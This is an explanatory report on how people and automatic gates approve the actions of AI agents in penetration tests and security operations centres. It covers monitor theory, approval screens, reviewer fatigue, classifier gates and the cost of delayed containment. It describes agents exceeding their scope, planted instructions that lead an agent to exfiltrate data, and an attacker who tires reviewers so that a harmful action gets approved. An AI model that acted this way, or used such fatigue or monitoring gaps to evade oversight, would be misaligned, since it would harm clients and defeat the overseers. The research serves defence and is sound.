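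A safety property can depend on earlier actions. Schneider's example is a rule against sending messages after reading a file. The monitor needs only two states, "no file read" and "file read", and it blocks any attempt to send in the second. In the four-network test, the harness could forbid the agent from sending data outside the company once it has opened a customer's record. Each request to send might look harmless to a tester who can't see what the agent opened earlier.

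An approval gate can't guarantee that the agent carries out a duty. Suppose the rules say that the agent must eventually remove the account it created at call 40. No partial run breaks this rule, because the agent could always remove the account later. The harness can impose a deadline by refusing further exploits after call 180 until the account is gone. This restriction is a safety property, but it still holds if the agent stops working at that point and leaves the account in place. Schneider notes the same gap in a policy for online sales, which can stop a seller from doing anything else after taking payment but can't make the seller deliver. To guarantee the cleanup, the harness would have to remove the account itself, which is more than a gate does.

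*What Can Be Enforced?* (Ray, 2026) extends the analysis to agents whose actions can't be undone. A gate that lets every compliant run proceed unchanged can enforce a safety property if and only if its memory can represent the histories that property allows. This holds only if the gate gets correct answers to the questions in its rules. Code can look up whether an address is in D, but deciding whether an exploit will disturb customers requires a judge, whose mistakes carry over to the gate.

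Schneider's first condition also rules out policies that require comparing runs. Pandey and colleagues give the example of an assistant that may tell others when its user is free but may not let the reasons the user is busy affect the answer. The assistant offers one free slot in a run where the user has an ordinary meeting, and a different free slot in a run where the meeting is a confidential interview. Either offer is acceptable alone, and only comparing the runs shows that the reason affected the answer. Pandey and colleagues prove that a monitor that checks single runs and never raises a false alarm can't detect any such violation.

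The researchers also asked nine language models to judge such cases. Judging one action at a time, eight blocked nothing in 30 trials each, and the ninth blocked an action in three trials. When shown both runs together, eight models flagged all 30 pairs and one flagged 17. This limit matters more for assistants that handle private information than for the payroll exclusion, which a monitor can enforce within a single run.

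Schneider's result also assumes that the monitor covers every relevant action and that the target can't tamper with it, as Anderson's reference monitor requires. A human reviewer who sees one request at a time may have less information than Schneider's monitor, which has the history of earlier actions.

### Approving actions, plans or consequences

How the tester learns the history depends on what the harness submits for approval. Approving single actions is the most exact method, because the tester accepts one command against one target and the harness can bind the approval to that command and target. But the tester has to remember or reconstruct everything that led up to the request.

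Approving a whole plan covers many actions with one decision and lets the tester consider how the steps fit together. At the start of the test, the plan might be to map A, confirm any weaknesses, and use a foothold there to reach B and C. Nobody yet knows about the file with the payroll login, so the plan can't cover how to use it. Binding is also weaker, because a description such as "explore B" matches many commands. Plan approval therefore works better when it sets limits that code can check on each call, such as the permitted addresses, testing hours and maximum number of scans. Yang and colleagues' scope statements were of this kind, since they gave conditions instead of a list of targets. Going outside the limits would need a new decision from someone with the authority to change them.

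Products don't always offer this choice. Michael and Roesner examined five commercial agents in mid-2026. Most of the agents asked for frequent decisions or relied on automatic reviewers that gave users little insight or control. The researchers found no way to grant approval in advance in ChatGPT's chat mode.

In a third approach, the person approves the consequence of an action, given everything that came before it. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with an agent that checks invoices. The user allows the agent to send an auditor only the summary totals. Instructions planted in a document lead the agent to copy the individual invoice lines into a report, which it then asks to send to the auditor. The tool, file name and recipient all look correct, but the agent made the file by copying in data it wasn't allowed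 to send.

The researchers gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them harmful, and showed them one of four approval screens.

| What the screen showed | Harmful requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact tool inputs | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| Exact inputs, the user's restrictions and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
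| The same facts, with the combined consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more information. Stating the consequence seems to have helped further, but the evidence is weak. After adjustment, results were 7.9 percentage points better than with the full log, with a 95 percent interval from 19.7 points better to 3.8 points worse. Stating the consequence did not help with violations that depended on a chain of several steps, where volunteers approved 7 of 30 harmful requests with either screen.

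Using these rates for *d* and keeping *c* at 0.9 and *b* at 0.95, the gate would stop 38 percent of harmful actions with the short description and 65 percent with the consequence screen. Professional testers might do better than unpaid volunteers, or worse if harmful requests were rare and the testers stopped expecting them.

In the earlier example, a backup server in B holds a copy of the payroll database. Suppose the agent asks to copy an archive of the server's files to the tester's machine. An ordinary request would show only the names of the two machines, both of which the agent may use. A consequence screen would also show that the archive contains payroll records, so the tester could refuse the transfer.

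An error in the statement could mislead the reviewer more than having no statement would. Hossain and colleagues' system builds the statement from a record of which files the agent made from which others, without using the agent's own account. The screen links each statement to the events it is based on. The researchers have not yet tested whether people notice when the statement is wrong.

The same record can also drive an automatic gate. In a separate test with two small language models and no human reviewers, the gate blocked any action that the record showed to be a violation and any action it could not trace. Harmful effects fell from 52 to 6 in 120 runs with one model and from 58 to 7 with the other. Each model completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate tasks. Hossain and colleagues suggest that a gate could refuse clear violations by itself and send people only the cases with an incomplete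 record.

A penetration test would produce many such cases, because the agent does much of its work on the client's machines, where the harness may not record which file came from which. When Hossain and colleagues removed part of the record, their monitor detected 51 of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, down from 69. When the monitor then blocked everything it could not trace, completion of legitimate tasks fell to 77 percent.

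## How many requests a reviewer can judge well

Volunteers who tried Hossain and colleagues' approval screens each judged 12 requests, half of them harmful. A tester who supervises a run of 200 calls may answer dozens of requests in a day, nearly all of them harmless. The tester's job is harder than the volunteers' because attention declines with repetition and people tend to overlook what they rarely see.

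### Fatigue, bias and rare targets

Approval fatigue is the decline in a reviewer's scrutiny as requests add up. Automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's suggestions, can affect even the first request. *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews decades of research on people who monitor automated systems or use decision aids. It describes errors of commission, which are following a wrong recommendation, and errors of omission, which are missing a problem because the machine did not flag it. Both experts and novices made these errors, and training did not prevent them. A tester who approves the payroll login at call 90 because the agent proposed it makes an error of commission.

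People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) describes an experiment in which people looked for tools in cluttered images, a task similar to screening baggage. They missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in a hundred did.

Neither work studied AI agents. An agent's reviewer has to work out what a command will do, which is harder than spotting an object in a picture, so their exact figures don't apply to agent review.

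### What 1,053 testers caught

The largest experiment on agent approvals is reported in Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026). Anthropic has a stake in the result, because the paper supports its decision to replace most approval requests in its coding agent with an automatic classifier. A research vendor hired 1,053 paid testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, which 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused. The refusal rate was about 17 percent when the command appeared early in a session and about 5 percent when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

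The decline fits approval fatigue, but fatigue can't be the main cause of the misses, since more than four in five testers also approved the command early on. Harmful requests were rare, and the testers were working in a test environment, where a bad command would have done them no harm. Both may have contributed. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, who saw harmful requests often, refused a much larger share of them with every screen, but the tasks and screens also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive. Part of the decline could also reflect who reached 50 requests, because people who click without reading get there sooner.

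The classifier blocked 937 of the same commands, or 89 percent. Of the 116 it allowed, the testers refused six. If the testers' errors had been independent of the classifier's, they would have refused about 16. Using both checks would have stopped 943 commands, or 89.6 percent, so the testers added almost nothing to the classifier.

This doesn't show that a classifier would do as well in a penetration test. The planted commands were clearly dangerous, and Claude Code's checker did much worse on Yang and colleagues' out-of-scope actions, which are more like the login at call 90.

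### What approval rates reveal

Anthropic also reports that Claude Code's users approve 97 percent of permission requests. That figure alone is weak evidence of carelessness, because if one request in a hundred were harmful, a perfect reviewer would approve 99 percent. Measuring how carefully people review requires requests whose right answer is known, such as the planted commands.

Users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents, compared with 3 percent of individual requests. They may well read plans more closely, although a rejection may only mean that the user prefers another approach.

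Many users choose to receive fewer approval requests. In mid-2026, 62 percent of users had at some point either switched off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions started with the checks off. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that new users approve everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience do so in more than 40 percent. Over a similar span of experience, the share of turns (single stretches of work by the agent) that users interrupt rises from 5 to 9 percent.

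Anthropic interprets the two trends as a change of strategy, from approving each step (in the loop) to watching and stepping in when needed (on the loop). But the most common reasons for interrupting were to supply technical context or corrections (32 percent) and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much (17 percent). These figures rest on Claude's own classification of the sessions. They are good evidence that experienced users steer the agent, but they don't show that users would stop a dangerous command in time, especially as half of all turns last less than about 45 seconds.

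### The arithmetic of a long day

A reviewer who caught 95 percent of harmful requests would be doing far better than anyone did in these experiments. Given 20 harmful requests, that reviewer would still miss one on average. If the judgements are independent, the chance of catching all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or 36 percent.

Real judgements are probably not independent, because a tired reviewer misses several requests in a row. In the extreme case, the reviewer is fully alert on 95 percent of days and approves everything on the rest. The reviewer still misses an average of one request in 20, but has a 95 percent chance of catching all 20 and a 5 percent chance of missing them all.

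Asking for approval more often can make review less effective if the reviewer catches a smaller share of harmful requests as the number of requests grows. Suppose that 10 of the 200 calls in the four-network test are harmful and spread evenly through the run, and that the tester catches 95 percent of the harmful calls among the first 40 and 40 percent of those that come later.

- **The gate holds all 200 calls.** Two harmful calls fall among the first 40 and eight come later, so the tester stops 2 × 0.95 + 8 × 0.4 = 5.1 on average.
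- **Rules select 40 calls for review, including eight of the harmful ones.** The tester stops 8 × 0.95 = 7.6 on average, although two harmful calls run without anyone seeing them.

The smaller gate stops more harmful calls than the larger one only if the rules select well. If they picked out just five of the harmful calls, the tester would stop 4.75, slightly fewer than with the larger gate. In the formula *c* × *d* × *b*, holding more calls raises *c* but can lower *d*.

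### A simulated reviewer

Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, explored this trade-off with 125 actions that a coding agent might propose. Turan labelled 42 as safe, 52 as needing approval and 31 as ones to block, and deliberately included many hard cases. A guard, made of fixed rules and a language model, gave each action a risk score from 0 to 100. Actions above a threshold went to a simulated reviewer, whose reliability after *ℓ* requests was

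*r*(*ℓ*) = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, *ℓ* − *C*))

Here *C* is the number of requests the reviewer can handle before tiring. With *C* = 25, the reviewer is always right up to request 25, right half the time at request 50, and right one time in five from request 65 onward.

| Capacity *C* | Share of actions sent to the reviewer at the safest setting | Dangerous actions that got through at that setting | Dangerous actions that got through when the reviewer saw everything |
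|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 64% | 56% | 69% |
| 25 | 64% | 42% | 57% |
| 50 | 72% | 22% | 39% |

In each case, sending every action to the reviewer was worse than sending about two thirds of them. The failure rates were high partly because the guard was weak and could catch every dangerous action only by also sending nearly every safe one for review.

Turan did not study human reviewers. The fatigue curve is an assumption, and Turan acknowledges that the main result follows from it. The curve also starts at 100 percent, far above the 17 percent for Anthropic's testers early in a session, and has no term for recovery after a break. The simulation therefore shows that the safest setting can be below full review, but not where it would be for a real tester.

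In a separate exercise, three AI personas with different attitudes to risk labelled the same actions. The cautious one rated 45 as safe and the pragmatic one 87. Agreement among the three, measured by Fleiss' kappa, was 0.52, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. If human reviewers disagree as much, a reviewer's catch rate also depends on whose standard counts as correct.

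The model also suggests that an attacker could get a harmful action approved by first tiring the reviewer with routine ones. With *C* = 25 and a guard that sends 88 percent of routine actions for review, a harmful action has about a 40 percent chance of approval after 50 routine ones. If the guard sends only 26 percent, the attacker needs about 100 routine actions before the reviewer begins to tire. In a penetration test, an intruder who already controls one of the tested machines might plant output that leads the agent to make many harmless requests before a harmful one.

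### When to ask

In *When Should Users Check?*, Zhou, Roy and colleagues (2025) treat the frequency of checks as a scheduling problem. They first watched eight people use commercial agents. When a result looked wrong, the participants usually went back through the record to find the first error, told the agent how to fix it, and waited while it redid the later steps.

The model estimates the time spent checking, finding errors and redoing work for every possible gap between checks. If each step succeeds with probability *p*, a stretch of *k* steps has no errors with probability *pᵏ*. An agent that gets each step right 87.5 percent of the time completes eight steps without error only 34 percent of the time. Checking less often saves review time but means a longer search for the error and more work to redo. The algorithm works backwards from the last step to find the set of checks with the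 lowest expected total time.

Forty-eight people then supervised a simulated agent on tasks of 8 to 16 steps. Tasks took 13.5 percent less time with the model's checks than with a single check at the end, and 81 percent of participants preferred the model's checks. Tasks with an early error took about 29 percent less time, but those with a late error took 4.5 percent longer. Each check was 38 percent quicker because there was less to look at.

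The comparison was with one check at the end, so it supports adding some checks to a run that has almost none, but it doesn't test whether a reviewer who is asked to approve every step should be asked less often. The model also assumes that a person who looks at an error will recognise it, yet in 5 of the 40 trials with real agents, participants failed to identify one. It measures only time, and while redoing a step can fix a shopping cart, it doesn't undo a crash of the customer portal. Zhou and colleagues suggest that future versions include factors besides time and require checks for high-stakes actions, however reliable the agent seems.

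### Ways to ask less, and what they give up

Deny and allow rules already handle the clear cases without a person, and Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a system that also replaces the human reviewer with a classifier. Fixed rules allow actions such as reading files, the classifier checks riskier ones, and a person takes over after three blocks in a row or 20 in a session. The classifier blocked only 0.4 percent of 10,000 ordinary calls. It missed 17 percent of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what its user wanted, though with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be between about 9 and 30 percent.

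In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier detected the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented to it. The company's default rules would also obstruct a penetration test, because they block an agent from searching credential stores for usable logins, which is part of a tester's job. A testing firm would have to write its own rules, and nobody would see the actions those rules wrongly allowed.

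Another approach sorts actions by risk. Huang and Zhou classify them by whether anyone can undo them and by how much damage they could do. In the four-network test, this might produce the following tiers:

| | Little damage if it goes wrong | Serious damage if it goes wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to undo** | Read a page on the website in A: run and log | Change a setting on the customer portal: ask the tester |
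| **Hard to undo** | Send a test message through the contact form: run, and perhaps review later | Run the exploit at call 15: ask the tester and someone who runs the portal |

Tiers like these could remove most requests. Anthropic estimates that only 0.8 percent of the actions agents take through its public interface are irreversible, although the share is probably higher in security testing. However, someone has to predict each action's effects, and a wrong prediction puts the action in the wrong tier. Finer tiers delay less safe work but take more effort to maintain. Scope also needs its own rule, because the tiers alone would put a gentle scan of network D in the top left cell.

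A harness can also combine many small requests into a few more detailed ones. At the median speeds of Hossain and colleagues' volunteers, 200 short requests take 54 minutes, while 40 requests that state the consequence take 22 minutes, so the tester could read more about each decision and still finish sooner. But each answer then covers several actions, and unless the screen lets the tester refuse them individually, refusing one means rejecting the whole group.

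Reviewing a sample afterwards puts the least pressure on the tester, but it can't prevent harmful calls because they have already run. It also misses most rare events. If 160 calls ran without review and four were harmful, a random sample of 16 would have about a 35 percent chance of including at least one harmful call. Sampling is more useful for estimating, over many runs, how often the rules make mistakes, so that the firm can correct them. The firm could also measure how often its testers miss harmful requests by occasionally showing them one that the harness would never run, even if they approved it.

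### Thousands of agents

One argument against relying on human review is the number of requests. TechTarget expects companies to deploy agents by the thousands (*AI agent security must move beyond human-in-the-loop, experts say*, 2026). Suppose 1,000 agents make 200 calls a day each. If reviewers worked as fast as the volunteers did with short requests, approving every call would take about 900 hours of work a day. If the harness sent reviewers fuller requests for only 0.8 percent of the calls, the 1,600 decisions would take about 15 hours.

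Two people could answer the 1,600 selected requests in a working day, but each would have to answer 800. The catch rate of Anthropic's testers had fallen to about 5 percent after 50 requests. Limiting each reviewer to 50 a day would take 32 people for the selected requests and 4,000 for all requests. Nobody has established 50 as a safe limit, but reviewers can lose attention long before the working day ends.

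ASIS International's *The Authority Gap* argues that, because of automation bias, people should audit the rules that constrain agents instead of reviewing individual actions. Security leaders quoted in IANS's *Black Hat* (2026) still want human oversight of high-risk actions, alongside narrow permissions and monitoring. Both positions leave most of the work on routine calls to rules, but they conflict over the few actions that could do serious damage. Even Anthropic, which found that its classifier caught far more than people did, recommends that users personally review high-stakes changes to live systems.

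There is little direct evidence that people review well when they receive only a few important requests. Hossain and colleagues' volunteers had only 12 requests to review, and even with the best screen they missed about a quarter of the harmful ones. The better reason to keep a person is that some decisions, such as whether to allow the exploit at call 15, depend on facts the harness doesn't have. The tester doesn't need to review the login at call 90, because code can check the address.

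## When waiting for approval costs more than acting

A penetration test can usually wait for its reviewer. Holding the exploit at call 15 for half an hour only delays the test. But when an agent defends a network, an intruder can keep working while the agent waits for approval.

### One alert from start to finish

In a security operations centre, software collects records from the company's machines and raises an alert when activity matches a detection rule. Thurner, Jost and colleagues (2026) interviewed 25 people who work in these centres for *From Chasing Ghosts to Missed Attacks*. Engineers maintain the rules and automated responses, managers weigh the risks to the business, and analysts examine the alerts. First-tier analysts close an alert or pass it to more experienced colleagues. A large centre may handle tens of thousands of alerts a day, and a closed alert may never get a second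 look, as Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) point out in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*.

Suppose the company with the four networks also uses an agent for defence. At two in the morning, a server in A that runs the customer portal starts renaming thousands of files. Ransomware, which encrypts files so that criminals can demand payment, often does this.

1. **Triage.** An agent can judge the alert alone, though many centres still want an analyst to close it.
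2. **Investigation.** The agent searches the logs for the account that is renaming the files, the program involved and the other machines the server has contacted. It only reads data at this stage.
3. **Containment.** The agent proposes to cut the server off from the network. The harness usually holds this step for a person, at least on an important server.
4. **Recovery.** Staff remove the intruder's access, restore the files and reconnect the server. An agent can draft the plan, but a person normally approves it, since a restored backup may overwrite good data.

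The evidence for agents gets thinner along this path. Bilal and colleagues closely examined 28 works on language models in network and cloud operations. Only 13 described operational systems, and none showed an agent running the whole cycle of changes and checks across a broad range of work. In *SOCpilot* (Barbieri, Meneses and colleagues, 2026), models from two companies drafted response plans for 200 real incidents at a financial-sector centre. A rule checker removed 466 actions that needed approval and broke the centre's policy, and the plans still covered as many of the analysts' own steps as before. *In-Context Autonomous Network Incident Response* (2026) reports that an agent's plans shortened recovery by 23 percent compared with other models, but the evaluation used simplified figures for how long actions take.

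### The delay model

A simple model shows when waiting for approval at the third step does more harm than it prevents. Let *p* be the probability that the attack is real, *λ* the loss per minute while it continues, *L* the review time in minutes and *C* the harm done by a wrong action.

expected cost of waiting = *p* × *λ* × *L*

expected cost of acting at once = (1 − *p*) × *C*

Acting at once is cheaper when *p* is greater than *C*/(*C* + *λL*).

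Suppose ransomware on the portal server costs $1,000 a minute and the analyst on call takes 30 minutes to respond. If the agent isolates the server when there is no ransomware, customers lose the portal for those 30 minutes and for another 10 while staff restore it. At $500 a minute, *C* is $20,000. Waiting and acting have the same expected cost when *p* = 0.4. At *p* = 0.7, waiting costs $21,000 and acting costs $6,000. At *p* = 0.1, waiting costs $3,000 and acting costs $18,000.

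An action that staff can easily reverse has a lower *C*, so it needs less certainty:

| Action | Harm if wrong (*C*) | Acting at once is cheaper when *p* exceeds |
|---|---|---|
| Suspend the account that is renaming the files | $2,000 | 6% |
| Cut the server off from the network | $20,000 | 40% |
| Erase the server and rebuild it | $200,000 | 87% |

An agent that is 50 percent sure of an attack could therefore justify the first two actions but not the third.

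In the model, the reviewer is always right, which makes waiting look better than it is. *Randomized Controlled Trials for Phishing Triage Agent* (Bono, 2025) reports a trial that Microsoft ran on its own product, in which analysts agreed with 54 percent of the agent's false claims that an email was malicious. If the analyst on call approved wrong isolations at that rate, the review would prevent only 46 percent of the $20,000, and the threshold would fall from 40 to 23 percent. Judging an email is a different task from judging an isolation, so this only illustrates how large the effect could be.

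Another assumption that favours acting is that isolation prevents all further loss. If the intruder already has a foothold elsewhere and isolation prevents only half the loss, the threshold rises to 57 percent. The model also needs an accurate *p*, leaves out the losses that a correct isolation causes customers, and assumes that losses build up at a steady rate.

### How fast intruders move

Losses rarely build up steadily, because an intrusion gets much worse when the intruder moves from the first machine to others. Security firms call the time between entry and this move the breakout time. CrowdStrike puts the average for criminal intrusions in 2025 at 29 minutes and the fastest at 27 seconds, according to TechFinitive's *CrowdStrike’s 2026 Global Threat Report*. ReliaQuest's *2026 annual cyber threat report* gives an average of 34 minutes and a minimum of four minutes. The fastest data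 theft in ReliaQuest's cases took six minutes, down from almost four and a half hours in 2024, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Accelerates Attacker Breakout Time to Just Four Minutes*.

Both firms sell detection and response services, so they benefit from alarming figures, and ReliaQuest's come from its own customers' incidents, but the two averages are close. If a review takes 30 minutes, an average intruder would reach a second machine at about the time the analyst answers, and isolating the first server would no longer be enough. The intruder could also get there before the answer, because breakout time is measured from entry and the alert may come later.

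Human reviewers are too slow to stop the fastest case. In a study by Hossain and colleagues, volunteers took a median of 33 seconds just to judge a request that stated its consequence. In tests of *SENTINEL-RL* (2026), a design for an automated operations centre, the median total response time was about six seconds.

But intruders have also become harder to recognise. CrowdStrike found no malware in 82 percent of its 2025 detections. An intruder who uses a stolen login and ordinary administrative tools looks much like an employee, so *p* may be low just when waiting would do the most damage.

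### How well agents judge alerts

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) compares waiting and acting in a simulation with 73 attack cases. When a person reviewed every alert, the simulated centre contained 32 attacks in a median of 28.7 minutes, with 76 reviews a day. Under the automatic policy, the harness isolated a user or machine if the model was at least 80 percent confident of an attack, closed alerts the model classified as benign, and sent the rest to a person. This cut the median time to 8.9 minutes and the reviews to six a day, but the centre contained only 17 attacks. Two of the policy's 16 daily actions were against innocent targets, such as an engineer working on an incident. Raising the threshold to 95 percent reduced this to 1.3 out of 14.

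The automatic policy missed attacks largely because it closed alerts automatically. Its isolations were fairly accurate, with seven correct for each wrongful one. At that rate, if each delayed response loses $30,000, acting at once is cheaper unless a wrongful isolation costs more than $210,000. A centre could isolate automatically at high confidence and send every other alert to a person, but the simulation did not include that policy.

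Tsegai and colleagues also found that agents dismiss attacks too easily. They tested five common agent designs on 1,247 alerts, 225 of them from attacks, and every design missed at least 40.4 percent of the attack alerts. The agents often closed an alert because a search returned nothing, although this showed only that one particular search had failed. Asking an agent to review its own decision made the results worse. One design corrected 16 wrong decisions this way but changed 79 correct ones to wrong ones.

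The researchers then built a team in which one agent must commit to a decision, another challenges it from a separate context, and a judge requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. The team missed 3.1 percent of attack alerts and sent 18.4 percent of all alerts to analysts. However, 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two detection rules that produced no benign alerts in the sample. A centre that escalated every alert from those two rules would have missed only 2.2 percent of attack alerts, so the benchmark provides little evidence of how well the team handles attacks that resemble normal work.

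Even when an agent is very accurate, *p* can be low if attacks are rare. The team escalated about 1 percent of benign alerts. In the benchmark, where 18 percent of alerts came from attacks, about 95 percent of its escalations were correct. If only one alert in 1,000 came from an attack, about 8 percent of its escalations would be correct at the same error rates. A *p* of 8 percent is high enough to justify suspending an account in the example above, but far too low to justify isolating the portal server.

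In other tests, agents were too ready to see an attack. In *SIR-Bench* (2026), an agent caught 97.1 percent of real attacks but mistook 85 of 319 false alarms for real attacks. *OpenSec* (2026) gave four leading models of the time containment tools and 40 simulated incidents each. When they acted, all four identified the real threat, but they also contained too much else. Whether an agent leans towards missing attacks or seeing false ones seems to depend on its design and task, so a centre would have to measure both kinds of error on its own alerts before it let an agent act.

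### What analysts leave to the model

Analysts have mostly used language models to understand evidence. *LLMs in the SOC* (Singh, Tariq and colleagues, 2025) studied 3,090 queries that 45 analysts at the security firm eSentire sent to GPT-4 over ten months. About 31 percent were about commands, typically what a command does, and 22 percent asked for help with writing. Only about 4 percent asked for a verdict, such as whether something was malicious. The researchers conclude that analysts prefer to make the decision themselves. But GPT-4 had no access to the systems in eSentire's security operations centre, and analysts were not allowed to give it confidential data, so it was poorly placed to give verdicts. eSentire and CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, supported the study.

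An agent that can see the evidence provides a better test. Banstola, Irving and colleagues (2026), in *It is Not Yet Another Tool*, spent 14 months in a university's operations centre, where two of the researchers worked as analysts. They built an agent that could investigate alerts but change nothing, and six other analysts used it on 108 tickets (the records of individual alerts). The analysts kept at least part of its text in 91 percent of their reports but agreed with its verdict in only 67 percent. In 34 reports, they removed the action it recommended.

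Local knowledge explains many of the disagreements. The agent called 40 alerts uncertain, and analysts closed 26 of those as benign. Fifteen of the 26 involved a type of network tunnel that would look odd in many companies but is ordinary among students, and none of the agent's tools gave it that fact. One of Thurner and colleagues' interviewees had a similar problem with a model that kept reporting the nightly backups as data theft.

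Analysts' judgments are not fully independent of the agent's. Bono randomly assigned 167 professional analysts to work with or without the agent. Those with it found up to 6.5 times as many malicious emails per minute, mainly because it removed benign ones from their queue. But Bono also planted errors in which the agent called a malicious email harmless and gave a plausible explanation. Analysts who saw these verdicts missed the threat 46 percent of the time, compared with 17 percent for those working without the agent. He concludes that reviewing the agent's "harmless" verdicts adds little, which supports how Microsoft's product already works. The same result could support having analysts judge some of those emails before they see the verdict.

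Practitioners disagree about letting agents respond by themselves. One of Thurner and colleagues' analysts considered automated responses too risky. Another thought delay was more dangerous and said, "If an account is accidentally locked, it's not a big deal". The second analyst was thinking of an action with a low *C* in the model.

None of these studies shows how people's judgement changes after years of working with an agent. Bilal and colleagues searched the literature up to 28 August 2026 and found no study mainly about the long-term human factors of a language-model agent in operational use. It is therefore unknown whether analysts in such centres gradually lose the skill to investigate alone, trust the agent too much or hand over incidents badly.

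Banstola and colleagues' fieldwork, published the following month, fills a small part of this gap, but their analysts used the agent for only the last four months of the fieldwork, and nobody independently checked the agent's accuracy. By the end, one analyst said, "I don't work tickets without the Companion", which may reflect the agent's usefulness or early dependence on it. A follow-up to Singh and colleagues' study will use two years of data, according to CSIRO's *AI cybersecurity study*, but it concerns analysts' use of a chatbot.

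### Between waiting and acting

A centre can also let the agent act first and have a person review the action afterwards. SENTINEL-RL allows this for reversible containment once a second agent has checked the evidence, but holds irreversible changes for a person to approve. *AgentSOC* (2026), a proof of concept, ranks possible responses by their effect on the business and holds the high-risk ones for approval.

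A false alarm is the hardest test for such arrangements. In a scenario from *SecODD* (2026), an agent sees mass file renaming on a critical server and isolates it, but the cause is an approved migration of files, and the isolation interrupts a service for customers. Suppose the same is true of the portal server. With the earlier figures, the options compare as follows:

| Arrangement | Cost if it is the migration | Cost if it is ransomware |
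|---|---|---|
| Hold the isolation for approval | $0 | $30,000 |
| Isolate at once and review after 30 minutes | $20,000 | $0 |
| Isolate for 15 minutes, then reconnect unless a person extends it | $12,500 | $15,000 |
| Suspend the account at once and review after 30 minutes | $2,000 | $0 if this stops the attack |

Suspending the account is the best option here because it pauses the migration but leaves the portal running. It won't stop the ransomware if it is running under several accounts, so the agent would have to check that the renaming had stopped and propose isolation if it hadn't.

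The 15-minute isolation is never the cheapest option in this example, whatever the value of *p*. It ends before the analyst arrives, so the company pays for an outage and then leaves the server exposed. A time limit makes more sense as protection against a reviewer who never answers. If nobody looked until eight in the morning, a false alarm would cost the company about $185,000 with an open-ended isolation, but at most $35,000 with a one-hour limit. If the attack were real, however, the one-hour limit would reconnect an infected server at three.

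The company can also approve an action in advance for a specific situation. The people who run the portal might agree that the agent may isolate the portal's server if there are two independent signs of ransomware and no planned work on the calendar. They can discuss this during working hours with all the relevant facts, so the agent doesn't have to wait for approval at two in the morning. *SecODD* proposes similar conditions, under which the agent loses its authority to act if information about planned changes is missing or after repeated false alarms on the same class of critical system.

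The calendar would have prevented this false alarm if someone had entered the migration. Requiring two signs might not have prevented it, because a migration can produce mass renaming and unusually heavy network traffic at the same time, just as the nightly backups looked like theft in several ways. The signs need to be ones that a single innocent cause is unlikely to produce together. Withdrawing authority after repeated mistakes helps only from the second or third outage onward, and an intruder who learned of the rule could set off false alarms to disable the defence.

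The company could also shorten the wait. If an analyst on call could reach the person running the migration and decide within five minutes, a real attack would cost $5,000 before containment instead of $30,000. A wrong isolation would cost $7,500, because staff would reverse it sooner. The agent would then need to be more than 60 percent sure of an attack before isolating the server without asking, up from 40 percent.

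## Authorisation, records and responsibility

The company that owns the four networks can authorise an agent to isolate the portal server at two in the morning because it owns the server. A testing firm has only the authority its client gives it, and nobody at the firm can add to that authority during the run.

### What written permission settles

The rules of engagement record who consented to which tests before testing begins. In the UK, the Computer Misuse Act 1990 makes it a crime to seek access to programs or data on a computer knowing that the access is unauthorised. Access is unauthorised if the person neither controls access nor has consent from someone who does. The US Computer Fraud and Abuse Act covers people who intentionally access a computer without authorisation or exceed their authorisation.

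Both laws depend on what a person knew or intended, which makes them awkward to apply to software that picks its own targets. If the agent connects to the payroll server at call 90 without asking, the tester may not have known about it. If the tester first approved a request that named a server in D, the approval wouldn't authorise the connection, but it could be evidence that the tester knew.

The firewall and the other limits on its tools restrain the agent; a signed authorisation does not. The authorisation also covers only systems the signatory has authority over, so a company can consent to tests of its own machines but needs a supplier's permission to test the supplier's systems.

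### The dispute between Cathedral and Anthropic

In October 2026, Cathedral and Anthropic disagreed publicly about a security test. Cathedral, a security start-up founded by former staff of the US Department of Government Efficiency, had used AI agents to look for ways into Anthropic's systems. According to Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, the test took place under Anthropic's authorised disclosure programme. Such programmes let outside researchers test a company's systems and report what they find. Both companies agree that the agents got into some of Anthropic's business systems through third-party software.

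Cathedral says its agents found the way in within 12 hours and reached meeting transcripts, salary and job offer details, and internal messages about advanced models. It warns that weaknesses in ordinary office software can endanger even the most advanced organisations. It says it limited its access to data to the absolute minimum, in line with good research practice.

Anthropic says Cathedral reached only a limited set of sales, personnel and IT systems, and no model weights, source code or customer conversations. A spokesperson adds in Tangermann (2026), *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours*, that the company's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral reported it, and that Anthropic cut off access the same day. Anthropic also accuses Cathedral of exaggerating the national security implications, not fully following the programme's rules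 and not disclosing everything it did, according to 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司称不到12小时攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), a Chinese summary of the Washington Post's reporting.

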